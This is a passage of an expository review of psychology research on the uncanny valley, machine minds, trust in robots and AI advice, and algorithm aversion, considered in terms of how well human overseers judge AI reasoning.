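The Corion experiments also revealed a problem with describing one mental capacity at a time, which is that readers infer others. Sentience made AI seem more harmful when the researchers varied it alone. But people who read that Corion could feel also rated it about 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale, though the text had not mentioned autonomy. Such inferences can't explain the Delta-Cray result, because Gray and Wegner's readers gave the computer that could feel the same rating for agency as the ordinary one. But these inferences could have affected other experiments that described only feelings.

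### Machines that read minds

In two experiments reported in *Mind-Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022), readers found a robot that detected people's thoughts eerier than one that detected their emotions. They read descriptions of different versions of the robot Ellix. One version could detect thoughts, such as whether someone knew the answer to a question, and another could detect emotions, such as whether someone felt anxious when answering. Among 335 readers, the version that detected thoughts scored 4.01 for eeriness on a seven-point scale and the one that detected emotions scored 3.37. In the second experiment, with 536 readers, the scores were 4.08 and 3.38. Both differences were a little over a third of a standard deviation.

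The researchers had predicted this from what people are used to. We read each other's emotions all the time, and most of us have some practice hiding our own, but nobody has practice hiding thoughts from a machine. This fits the explanation of the Delta-Cray result, namely that people are unsettled by the ability they don't expect, whether it involves thought or feeling. It fits less well with the idea that machines unsettle people by threatening human distinctiveness. The first of the two experiments also measured worries about human identity, which did not differ significantly between the robots.

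That experiment included a third robot with the same hundred sensors trained on people's eyes, faces and posture, and the same AI system to interpret the data. Its description called it a useful tool for daily life and did not mention detecting thoughts or emotions. Readers rated its eeriness at 3.50, about the same as the emotion detector's. The obedient tool in the later Ellix experiments scored 1.91 and 2.40 on the same scale. The samples differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the thought of being watched can unsettle people even if nobody tells them the machine can read minds.

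In *Mind-Reading Machines*, Grundke and colleagues also mention an experiment by Jin Kang and Shyam Sundar that is unusually relevant to oversight, because the robot could be right or wrong. The robot either recognised that a person was being sarcastic or missed it, and people evaluated it more negatively when it recognised the sarcasm. Disliking the robot is not quite the same as finding it eerie, and recognising sarcasm is a social skill rather than a piece of reasoning. But if overseers reacted this way to a diagnosis or a proof, they would be warier of correct work than of incorrect work. They would then do better to trust the work that bothered them, because their wariness, used to detect errors, would have a d′ below zero in signal detection theory.

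A reasoning trace might cause a milder form of this unease. If a model answers an objection just as the reader thinks of it, it may seem to have read her mind. Answering objections as they arise is a mark of good exposition, and she would be grateful for it in a textbook.

### Less mind, or more

Yam et al. (2021) found that humanlike robots seemed less uncanny when their apparent ability to feel was removed. They took this idea from research on dehumanisation, in which people stop seeing the minds of other people. The result supports Gray and Wegner's view that an apparent ability to feel makes machines eerie. Instructing a reasoning model to write in a flat tone and never mention worry might also make it less unsettling, but its proofs would contain as many errors as before.

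Quadflieg and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They showed 155 people 40 pictures of the same type of robot interacting with humans, such as giving directions, hugging someone or donating money to a beggar. For each picture, people rated the robot's intelligence, its capacity for emotion and its eeriness, among other things. The less of a typical human mind the robot seemed to have, the eerier people found it. Each one-point drop in rated intelligence, on a seven-point scale, went with about a fifth of a point more eeriness. The link with emotion was weaker, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how animate and humanlike the robot looked.

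They repeated the study in a laboratory with 106 people and added matching pictures of two humans. Humans seemed eerier when they appeared less able to feel, which agrees with the earlier result about the man without feelings. For robots, the capacity for emotion made no difference. Lack of intelligence still predicted eeriness, but lack of usefulness predicted it more strongly.

Although this result seems the most encouraging of the group for oversight, the ratings concerned only how clever a robot looked in a photograph. If people find a machine eerie because it seems stupid or useless, their unease is at least related to competence. But fluent prose looks clever whether or not its argument is sound, so people relying on unease at apparent stupidity would have missed the defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

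The direction of cause is also uncertain, because somebody who finds a picture creepy may rate the robot lower on everything else. In the first of the two studies, the eeriness scale ran from "reassuring" to "eerie", so a robot that was only dull would also have scored closer to "eerie". The laboratory study measured eeriness on a separate scale and still found the link with intelligence, which makes the flaw in the first scale less of a problem.

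The conflict with the Delta-Cray result comes partly from a difference in method. Gray and Wegner told people that a computer could feel, which nobody believes of an ordinary computer. Quadflieg and colleagues let people form their own impression, and a robot hugging someone may have seemed friendly rather than sentient. Reading a model's reasoning is more like the second study, because readers of a proof aren't told whether its writer can feel.

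### Appearance against mind

A more basic objection is that a machine's apparent mind may matter little compared with its looks. In 2024, Karl MacDorman reported a meta-regression, which statistically compared the results of earlier experiments, and a new experiment. He found that a machine's appearance mattered more than the mind people ascribed to it. Grundke and colleagues cite his paper and two others as evidence that appearance may be the stronger cause of aversion. Ratajczyk's doctoral dissertation likewise found that appearance was the main influence on eeriness. Whether a character's looks matched its apparent mind instead affected how likeable and realistic it seemed.

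Other evidence also suggests that the uncanny valley can occur without perceiving a mind. Monkeys show it too, as Gray and Wegner acknowledged, and monkeys seem unlikely to be wondering whether what they see is conscious. Configural processing, the theory that did best in Diel and MacDorman's comparison, does not require anyone to perceive a mind.

Effect sizes do not settle whether a machine's appearance or its apparent mind unsettles people more. The meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues found an average uncanny valley effect of about one standard deviation, across studies that mostly varied how things looked. Describing Ellix as having a mind produced an effect nearly as large. But a text vignette gives people nothing else to react to, so the mind is bound to stand out. The same description might have little effect if people could also see an android's face. Experiments that vary both appearance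 and mind are a better test, and MacDorman's conclusion favours appearance.

MacDorman had reservations about extending this to AI without a body, and they matter here because a written proof has no face or body to react to. His finding could apply to text in two ways. One is that readers with nothing to look at can react only to the supposed mind, so experiments with vignettes are the right guide after all. The other is that the prose itself serves as the appearance. A reader sees the wording, the layout and the oddly placed emphasis before she forms any view of the mind that produced them, and Diel and Lewis's students found crooked letters eerie even when the sentences were ordinary. If the second view is right, unease at machine reasoning would depend mostly on style, and a model could remove it by writing better.

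Grundke and colleagues defend the use of text on different grounds, arguing that eeriness has always been about more than looks. Ernst Jentsch and Sigmund Freud, in older psychological writing on the uncanny, traced it to finding something unfamiliar in a familiar setting. A textbook proof with one alien step would fit that description. None of the experiments that described machine minds to participants used anything like such a proof, so applying the idea to one remains an argument by analogy.

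### Who feels uneasy

People differ greatly in how uneasy the same machine makes them. In the American experiment with Ellix, people's general attitude to robots accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in eeriness, and the description of the robot accounted for 12 per cent. In the German experiment, each accounted for about 20 per cent. People who already disliked robots also reacted more strongly to the difference between the descriptions. Among Germans with a fairly negative attitude, describing Ellix as having a mind added nearly two points to its eeriness, compared with about one point among those with a fairly positive attitude.

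If unease lowers a reviewer's threshold for rejecting an argument, two reviewers who are equally good at finding flaws may reject very different numbers of arguments because one of them already disliked robots. Their manager might wrongly conclude that the reviewer who rejects more is more careful.

Enjoying technology had the opposite effect. A mind made Ellix 1.67 points eerier for Americans fairly low in what the researchers call technology affinity, and 1.00 point eerier for those fairly high in it. The German figures were 2.00 and 0.97. People who oversee AI for a living probably like technology more than most, so the averages from these experiments may overstate their unease.

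That result need not conflict with the greeble experiment, in which five days of training made students more sensitive to distorted figures, because the two concern different kinds of familiarity. The students had learned what a normal greeble looks like, whereas technology affinity is a liking for dealing with machines. A mathematician who has read thousands of human proofs and avoids gadgets could be sensitive for both reasons. A software engineer who loves new tools but seldom reads proofs could be the calmest reviewer available, but not necessarily a good one.

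Researchers have had less success predicting unease from general personality traits and beliefs. The Ellix experiments tested whether religious people would find a robot with a mind especially eerie, since such a robot might challenge the idea that God made humans unique. In Germany, more religious people found both robots slightly eerier, but religious belief had no detectable effect in the United States. People who tend to see human traits in cars or trees reacted much like everyone else. Ratajczyk found that beliefs about human uniqueness altered people's reactions, mainly to the humanlike characters that were already uncanny, so the idea can't be ruled out.

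MacDorman and Entezari (2015) looked for traits that make people rate androids as eerier and less warm. Grundke and colleagues list anxiety, a need for structure and a wariness of mistakes among the traits from this and similar studies. Wariness of mistakes could confound studies of oversight, because people who worry about mistakes are likely to check work carefully and may also be more prone to unease. A study that only compared uneasy reviewers with calm ones might find that the uneasy ones caught more errors, even if the unease had no effect. Researchers would have to create unease in some reviewers, chosen at random, to find out what it does.

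Conscientiousness may work differently. In the second mind-reading experiment, people fairly low in conscientiousness rated the thought-detecting robot more than a point eerier than the emotion-detecting one, while those fairly high in it rated the two about the same. Grundke and colleagues had not predicted this result, and conscientiousness was the only one of six personality traits to show such a pattern, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

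### What a description can show

Vignettes let researchers change one supposed ability and keep the rest of the text the same, which is hard to do with a working system. Grundke and colleagues point out that vignettes are often the only way to study robots that do not exist yet, though they are less realistic. That justification is weaker for studies of reasoning than for studies of feeling, because researchers can show participants several pages of a model's reasoning but have no computer known to feel hunger.

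The people in these experiments mostly read about machine minds without seeing them at work. Readers of the Delta-Cray description learned that the computer could plan, but they never saw a plan or had any reason to wonder whether it was good. The experiments also selected for attentive readers. Grundke and colleagues excluded 83 people across their two experiments for failing to identify which version of Ellix they had read about. This makes sense for testing the description, but a busy radiologist may pay no attention to what sort of mind her software has.

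More importantly for oversight, the experiments on described minds gave people no right or wrong outputs to accept or reject, so researchers cannot calculate a hit rate or a false-rejection rate. A reader who rates Ellix 6 out of 7 for eeriness might check its work well, refuse to use it, or approve everything without checking.

A description of a system also applies equally to everything the system produces. Reading that a model can feel fear gives an overseer no reason to doubt the model's flawed proofs more than its sound ones.

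## Experiments that measure both eeriness and trust

Other experiments measure both how eerie people find an artificial character and how much they trust it. Of the 53 that Alipour and colleagues had found by October 2024, 41 tested whether the uncanny valley affected trust. Seventeen reported a direct effect, 24 reported an effect that depended on or worked through another factor, such as the user's age or the robot's job, and 10 reported no effect. Ten studies reported both kinds of effect, so the figures add up to more than 41. Of the remaining 12 studies, seven failed to produce an uncanny valley and five did not properly test the link.

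Most researchers who looked for a link between eeriness and trust found one, and usually people trusted the eerier character less. But the count overstates the strength of the evidence. Alipour and colleagues recorded each paper's conclusion without assessing whether it was correct. Fourteen of the studies had fewer than 50 participants, and the count gives each of them as much weight as a study of several hundred.

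"Trust" also means different things in these studies. Some researchers asked people directly whether they trusted the character. Others asked whether it seemed competent or credible, or whether people would use it, follow its advice or buy what it recommended. Among the studies that tested the link with eeriness, 11 of the 17 that measured trust itself found a direct effect, compared with 5 of the 17 that measured intentions and 1 of the 7 that measured qualities such as competence. The groups are small and the studies differ widely, but eeriness may affect stated trust more than intentions.

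Very few of the 53 studies involved anything like a written argument. Twenty-five used robots and 21 used animated characters, but only two used chatbots. In 42 studies, participants looked at pictures, videos or transcripts and never interacted with the character. Forty-six studies relied entirely on self-reports, and only seven recorded behaviour. Five of those seven used pictures or imagined situations. In the other two, people played a game with a robot in real time, but the researchers measured how competent the robot seemed, so none of the 53 studies measured trust through behaviour in a live interaction.

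### Money entrusted to robot faces

*Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners* (2016), by Maya Mathur and David Reichling, is perhaps the strongest evidence that eeriness directly reduces trust, according to Alipour and colleagues. Mathur and Reichling collected photographs of 80 real robots' faces. They asked 66 people how mechanical or human the faces looked, and another 342 how friendly or creepy it would be to meet each robot. As the faces became more human, people liked them more, then less, then more again, as Mori had guessed. Another 334 people played an investment game in which they saw a robot's face and decided how much virtual money, up to $100, to entrust to it. The amounts followed a similar curve, so the robots in the valley received less. The researchers found the same pattern with a second set of faces, which they had composed digitally.

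This is better evidence than a rating of trust, because players had to commit to an amount. But it may not be evidence about eeriness. Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, reused the question about liking and printed its wording. The scale ran from "Less friendly; more unpleasant and creepy" to "More friendly and pleasant; less creepy", so a robot that looked surly would score much like one that looked creepy. Players may have withheld money from robots that unsettled them or just from robots they disliked.

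The uncanny valley in liking is well established, at least for faces. In the 2020 study, 358 people in four countries rated 182 robot and human faces, and liking again dipped and then recovered as the faces became more humanlike. The dip came closer to the mechanical end than Mori's graph suggests, and even the best-liked mechanical robots were rated moderately dislikable. The researchers did not ask about trust this time.

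*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drop in a trust game. The researchers first had 1,000 people judge five series of computer-generated images that ran from machine-like to human, and chose a series with a deep uncanny valley. Then 730 people decided how much of their money to send to a bot shown in one of these images. The bot received triple that amount and could return some of it or keep it all. On average, people sent more than half their money to every bot except the one with the uncanny face.

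Because the images differed in many ways besides eeriness, including attractiveness, Oudah and colleagues ran a follow-up with 150 new players that used only two of the images and varied the text beneath them. People sent more money to a bot described as able to plan and control itself, whether or not the text also said that it could feel pain. Gray and Wegner had found that people were most unnerved by an imaginary computer that could feel, but this result gives no sign that feeling makes people trust a machine less. Oudah and colleagues reported no eeriness ratings for the follow-up, however, so the players may not have minded a bot that could feel.

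Trust in these games also differs from trust in a piece of reasoning. A player judges whether her partner intends to share the money. Someone checking a proof needs to know whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and even a well-meaning author can make a mistake there.

### Effects that depend on the job or disappear

Eeriness seems to affect trust less when a character's job demands more expertise. Jung and colleagues (2021) showed 505 people in South Korea pictures of five humanoid robots, from very mechanical to almost human, and described them as either hotel receptionists or tutors. An almost human robot made people the most uneasy. Trust dipped for robots of intermediate human likeness in both jobs, but less for the tutors. Alipour and colleagues found similar results elsewhere and suggest that people care less about a machine's looks when the work is difficult. If so, eeriness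 would matter less in the work that most needs overseers, such as medicine and mathematics. However, Jung and colleagues measured trust with one question about a picture, and no participant was tutored or checked in by a robot.

Tu and colleagues (2020) had 255 people aged 18 to 87 rate robot faces. Younger and middle-aged people found nearly human faces less trustworthy, while people aged 60 and over trusted robots more the more human they looked. If unease protects overseers from trusting a machine too much, it might protect older overseers less.

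Kim (2022) tested cartoonish and very realistic avatars on 119 participants. The realistic avatars seemed more uncanny but just as trustworthy. Alipour and colleagues use this as their example of a null result, but their review also lists it among the studies that failed to create eeriness as intended, so it is weak evidence either way.

A study by Dai and MacDorman (2021) is more useful because it clearly produced eeriness. In it, 441 people played patients in a video consultation with a doctor who appeared in one of five forms, from a cartoon to a real person. Before the consultation, people found the doctor eerier as a 3D animation than as a cartoon or a real person. Afterwards, eeriness had no significant effect on how competent the doctor seemed or on whether people intended to follow his advice. People were more willing to follow it when he was friendly and made eye contact. The study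 was too small to rule out a modest effect of the doctor's appearance, but it does not support the idea that a creepy adviser makes people more cautious.

In a related experiment with 738 students, MacDorman (2019) found that an animated doctor was more persuasive than a filmed one, although the animation probably did not seem eerier. Patel and MacDorman (2015) concluded that people's compliance depended more on the advice itself than on how the adviser looked.

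Cornelius and colleagues (2023) found the opposite with virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products on social media. Their 368 participants rated an imperfectly human influencer as the eeriest and least credible, and less realistic ones as the most persuasive. The results may differ because a patient can weigh the content of a doctor's advice, whereas an influencer relies heavily on charm. An argument is more like the doctor's advice. Eerie characters are sometimes less persuasive, but an overseer can't count on that.

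People may also tolerate an eerie machine because they expect it to be useful. Stein and colleagues (2020) showed 134 people artificial agents that varied in appearance and in how complex their minds were said to be. The eeriest agent had a human-like body but ran on a simple algorithm. People still saw the human-like agents as more useful, and they were no less willing to interact with the eeriest one again. A manager who buys a strange but capable system for her staff may likewise be accepting its eeriness because she expects it to be useful.

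### Why less trust is not better calibration

Trust ratings alone cannot show whether an agent's eeriness makes people's trust in it more or less accurate. Suppose people rate their trust in an eerie agent at 50 out of 100 and in an ordinary one at 70. If both agents are right nine times out of ten, the eeriness has put people off a good adviser. If both are right half the time, it has brought their trust closer to how reliable the agent is.

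Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, asked people whether they would trust a pictured robot, and half said yes. They then showed a robot with a face. Of the 37 people who had trusted the first robot, 20 now said no or were unsure. Among those who had been unsure at first, 52 per cent now said yes. Neither robot had done anything that could have justified these changes.

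The investment games have the same problem. Players met each robot once, saw only its picture, and had no record of how it had treated anyone else. There was no correct amount to entrust to it, so the experimenters could not have told whether players who gave less to the uncanny faces were prudent or prejudiced.

To find out whether unease improves calibration, researchers would need to record which advice people took from an eerie agent and an ordinary one when both gave a mixture of right and wrong advice. They could then check whether people were better at telling right advice from wrong with the eerie agent (a higher d′) or just accepted less of its advice overall. People might well report less trust in the eerie agent in either case.

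A second experiment could vary how reliable the agents were, to test whether people adjust their trust to an eerie agent's track record as readily as to an ordinary one's. Alipour and colleagues recommend live interaction, behavioural measures and studies that follow people over several sessions. These would help, but a live experiment with an agent that was always right would not show whether eeriness helps people notice errors. Their review describes no experiment that compared how often people followed an eerie agent's right advice with how often they followed its wrong advice.

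The closest experiment studied human likeness rather than eeriness. In *More Human-Likeness, More Trust?* (2019), Kulms and Kopp had people work on a task with an adviser that appeared to be a computer, a virtual character or a human. People tended to say they trusted a more human-like adviser more, but its appearance did not affect whether they followed its advice, which depended mainly on how good the advice was. Asking only about trust would have missed this difference. Participants may have judged the advice on its merits but answered the trust questions from a general impression of the adviser.

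If eeriness works in the same way, an overseer could call a system untrustworthy and still accept its output whenever the output looked right. That may be good or bad, depending on how well she can judge the output. In an experiment by Kaate and colleagues (2023), professionals did a design task using profiles of imaginary customers, which came as text, with a photograph or as deepfake videos. They found the videos eerier and less credible, and were less willing to use them, but did not spend more or less time on the task. The comparison is rough because a video takes a set time to watch, but distaste for the source apparently did not make people work longer.

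### Advice from a machine that seems to feel

The best evidence for language models comes from *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025). In the study, 410 adults in the United States answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so the researchers could control its accuracy and format. It was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for the participants' first answers.

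Participants also rated ChatGPT, from 1 to 100, on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. The averages were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience followed its advice less often, though this second link was weaker.

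The gap between what participants said and what they did was clearer for beliefs about consciousness. More than half thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. The more conscious they thought it was, the more they said they trusted it in general, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation with how often they took its advice was −0.10. That is too weak to establish that they took it less often, but the data were strong evidence against their taking it more often. A survey alone would have suggested that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people rely on it.

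Colombatto and colleagues did find that stated trust predicted behaviour, especially when the question was specific. Stated trust in ChatGPT's advice on the quiz had a correlation of 0.58 with how often people took it, compared with 0.41 for stated trust in its advice generally. Most people who rate an android's photograph have no task at hand, so their trust ratings are probably a weaker guide to behaviour.

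The advice did not significantly improve participants' accuracy, which was 63.1 per cent after they had seen all of it. They initially disagreed with ChatGPT on 39 per cent of the questions and switched to its answer in 58 per cent of those cases. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever they disagreed, either the participant or ChatGPT was right. The averages imply that participants accepted about 60 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them and about 57 per cent of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell one from the other (d′ below 0.1).

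Anything that made participants take less advice was therefore likely to make them reject right and wrong answers almost equally. This looks much more like blanket distrust than appropriate scepticism. The distrust was harmless here only because the advice was about as accurate as the participants. Always switching to ChatGPT's answer would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time on average, and never switching 62.7 per cent. If ChatGPT's answers had been right 90 per cent of the time, people who hesitated to take its advice because it seemed able to feel would have missed many correct answers.

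Participants did not adjust to the quality of the advice either. Those who happened to receive more accurate advice did not accept significantly more of it, and participants were no warier in the second half of the quiz than in the first. They had little feedback to learn from, since the only feedback described in the study came on occasional questions that checked whether they remembered ChatGPT's last answer. Overseers often lack feedback too, because nobody tells them which of the reports they approved were wrong.

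The study is correlational and did not measure eeriness. People who see feelings in a chatbot may differ from others in ways that also affect how they take advice. For instance, participants who often used companion apps such as Replika saw more consciousness in ChatGPT and took less of its advice on the quiz. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may consider an emotional machine volatile or biased, which would be a judgement about its reliability rather than unease. Unease is another possible explanation, because readers in earlier experiments reacted strongly to machines that feel, but the data are consistent with both.

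The subject of the advice probably matters as well. The capacity for emotion doesn't help in comparing the populations of Colombia and Germany, but the researchers point out that it may matter more when people want advice on a relationship or their mental health.

### A counsellor that describes its own pain

In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) studied this more personal kind of advice. They had 193 Korean university students chat briefly by text about stress, relationships and managing time with an AI counsellor called Cure. Half saw a picture of a faceless device beside the messages, and the other half saw a photograph of a woman. The conversation followed a script, and students chose their replies from prepared answers.

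Cure gave the same information about each topic in three ways. It stated the information as fact, described a painful experience that somebody else had told it about, or described the experience as its own and talked about how much it had hurt. In a separate study, 41 adults read all three versions, and the more Cure disclosed, the more capacity for feeling they saw in it.

The effect of talking about feelings depended on the picture. On a seven-point scale of how close students felt to Cure, the version pictured as a device scored 3.25 when it stated facts, 4.21 when it retold someone else's story and 3.45 when it claimed the pain as its own. When the same words came with a picture of a woman, the scores rose as Cure went into greater depth, from 2.90 to 3.35 to 4.11.

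The results for trust went in the same direction but were weaker. The device scored 4.12, 4.37 and 3.60, and none of the differences between these scores was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the woman's photograph, trust rose from 3.19 when Cure stated facts to 4.26 when it described its own pain, a significant difference.

Jang and colleagues did not measure eeriness, so the device's scores are not clear evidence of the uncanny valley that the paper's title suggests. They asked whether Cure's remarks seemed inappropriate and found no significant differences, so students probably did not mark the device down because they thought its remarks were inappropriate. They may have found its claim to be hurt creepy, or they may not have believed it.

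The peak in the device's scores also needs confirmation. Jang and colleagues excluded 21 participants, all from the group in which the device retold somebody else's story, because many responses had arrived in a short time and looked unlike the rest. The exclusion may well have been right, but that group's high scores form the peak. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis, and they identified the shape of the pattern only after seeing the results.

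The trust scores are troubling for oversight even without an uncanny valley. They measured how students rated Cure's ability as a counsellor, including whether it could accurately analyse their state of mind. Cure gave equivalent information in every version, yet students who saw the woman rated that ability more than a point higher when Cure claimed to have suffered. The claim was scripted and untrue, and even a true one would not have been evidence of competence. If seeing the device unsettled any students, their unease may have kept them from making a similar mistake. But an overseer who relied on unease would lose that protection as soon as a designer changed the picture.

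Most people now encounter language models as plain text, without a device or a woman beside it. Jang and colleagues did not test text alone, and say they can't tell whether readers would react to it as participants did to the device or to the woman.

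## Experiments on taking and rejecting machine advice

In another large group of experiments, people receive advice from a machine and decide how far to follow it, often with money at stake. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. In the two best-known studies, the machine was a statistical formula with no face and no apparent mind, so eeriness is unlikely to explain any rejection of its advice.

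### The same advice with a different label

The simplest test is to give everyone identical advice and change only how its source is described. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only averaged the guesses.

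Participants could then change their guess. The researchers measured how far they moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Somebody who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and then changed to 153 would have given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45 per cent when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 per cent when they thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people predicted how high songs would rank in the charts (37 per cent for an algorithm against 21 for people) and whom a stranger would find attractive (38 against 26). They also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

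In an experiment with 403 people, 88 per cent chose to stake a bonus on a statistical model over another participant, but only 66 per cent chose the model over themselves. Some apparent aversion to machines may therefore be ordinary overconfidence. An overseer who overrules a system usually replaces its judgement with her own, so overconfidence could lead her to reject its output even if she has nothing against machines.

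Expertise seems to make people less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues gave 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same four questions, such as whether Britain would start the formal process of leaving the EU by a certain date. The professionals largely ignored advice from algorithms and people alike. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. A manager who saw only how often the professionals rejected a machine's advice might think they distrusted machines, even though they gave people's advice no more weight.

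Most of the advice in these experiments was good, so people generally gained by following it. The experiments do not show whether people can spot bad advice.

### After people see a machine err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, on how people respond to seeing a machine's mistakes. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and had to predict, from information in real students' applications, how well those students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information.

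The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answer after each. A second saw the model's predictions and the right answers, a third made their own predictions and also saw the model's, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students. They had to make one choice for all ten.

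In the practice round, the model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants who competed with it. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when people chose between betting on the model and betting on another participant. It happened again when the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, though people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even the people who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than the comparison group was.

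Participants were more forgiving of people than of the model. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among those who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, lowered people's confidence in themselves from 2.70 to 2.47, but this drop was not significant.

The two founding studies are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants never saw how well the algorithm had done, and that participants in the earlier experiments who hadn't seen this either had preferred the algorithm or been indifferent. People seem willing to follow an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, but mistakes may not always put them off. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 87 people made a series of forecasts with the help of a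 generally good algorithm. They showed no aversion immediately after it gave them bad advice, and the results suggested that they relied on it more over time. The study was small, and participants could take a little of the advice each time rather than having to accept or reject the algorithm once.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, seeing the model's errors made people's beliefs about it more accurate but their choices worse. In the larger of the airline studies, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen it perform expected about 15. The true figure was 6. But the right choice depended on whether the model was better than the alternative, and it still was. An overseer can likewise discover real faults in a system and then wrongly conclude that she would do better without it.

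The experiments also gave participants no way to act on appropriate scepticism. A participant who noticed that the model did badly with a certain kind of student could not overrule it for those students alone. She had to rely on it all ten times or not at all, so the studies measured how people judge a system overall rather than how well they pick out its errors.

### What the pooled results show

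Three large meta-analyses from 2025 combine the results of this research. They report the difference between people's responses to AI and to humans in standard deviations (d), with a negative d meaning that people responded better to humans.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues analysed 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and feel no need for personal treatment. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans, with a moderate effect (d = −0.50). With an effect of that size, if one person judged the AI and another judged the human, the second would respond more favourably about 64 per cent of the time.

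Meike Zehnle, Christian Hildebrand and Ana Valenzuela, in *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), pooled 440 results from 76,142 people in consumer research. The average d was −0.21, but results varied widely. Their model's prediction interval implies that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20, a very strong aversion to AI, to 0.78, a strong preference for it. Responses were more negative in areas such as transport and public safety than in business. They became less negative over two decades, and aversion almost vanished in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the reported aversion may come from asking people about imaginary situations.

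*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) analysed 287 results representing more than 119,000 people and similarly found a small reluctance to accept AI, which had decreased over time. The meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than the numbers of participants suggest.

The two analyses disagree about how people respond to AI with a body, which matters for unease. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots and other embodied AI. *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary of the work by Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, says that people do not trust AI when it seems "awkwardly human", which sounds like the uncanny valley. But Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. The analyses cover different studies and classify AI differently,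 which may explain the conflict. In either case, whether an AI is a robot is a poor measure of eeriness, since many robots look nothing like people.

People also respond differently when they have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that compared people who had to decide whether to follow advice with bystanders who only evaluated it. The deciders generally preferred human advice, while the bystanders showed no significant preference. Someone might rate a health plan written by AI as highly as a doctor's but hesitate to adopt it. Qin and colleagues found a related difference in that appreciation was stronger in what people said than in what they did.

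An overseer makes decisions, so this evidence suggests she would be more wary of AI than people who only rate its work. But the same meta-analysis found that deciders' preference for humans was weaker when the matter was remote from their own lives. A bank employee who checks an automated loan decision isn't personally affected by it, so she may be less wary of the system than the applicant would be, although an error could do the applicant a great deal of harm. These studies also compare a machine with a human adviser, whereas the employee's only human alternative to the system is usually herself.

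### Whether aversion is unease

Unease could be one cause of aversion, but researchers have proposed several others. One, listed by Dietvorst and colleagues, is that people want perfect forecasts. People may know that a model is better on average but choose a human because they think a human is more likely to be exactly right. The data contradict this, since people in every group thought the model more likely than a human to make a perfect prediction. Even among participants in the larger airline study who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, 55 per cent of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

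Another version of the idea is that people expect machines to make no mistakes and feel let down when they do. Participants did start with unrealistically high expectations of the model, guessing that it would get 30 rankings exactly right. They also thought it was better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an error on an easy task could be especially damaging. But when researchers in the smaller airline study asked how the model had performed compared with expectations, people who had seen its errors gave average answers of 2.99 and 3.11 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), so they did not report being disappointed. The question came at the end, so they may have forgotten what they had expected.

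The second explanation is that people think a machine cannot consider their particular circumstances. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu says that people see AI as "impersonal and operating in a rote manner", and want a recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from everyone else. This fits the results for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. This worry also concerns a possible fault in the system, because a program that ignores a patient's unusual history may misdiagnose her.

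But the need for personal treatment cannot explain all aversion. Participants in the business school studies thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually. Participants in the airline studies did not think people were better at treating each state individually, and in the larger study they thought the model was better. They still turned away from it after seeing its errors. Logg and colleagues, by contrast, found appreciation of algorithmic advice even when people predicted romantic attraction, a very personal subject, though the attraction was someone else's.

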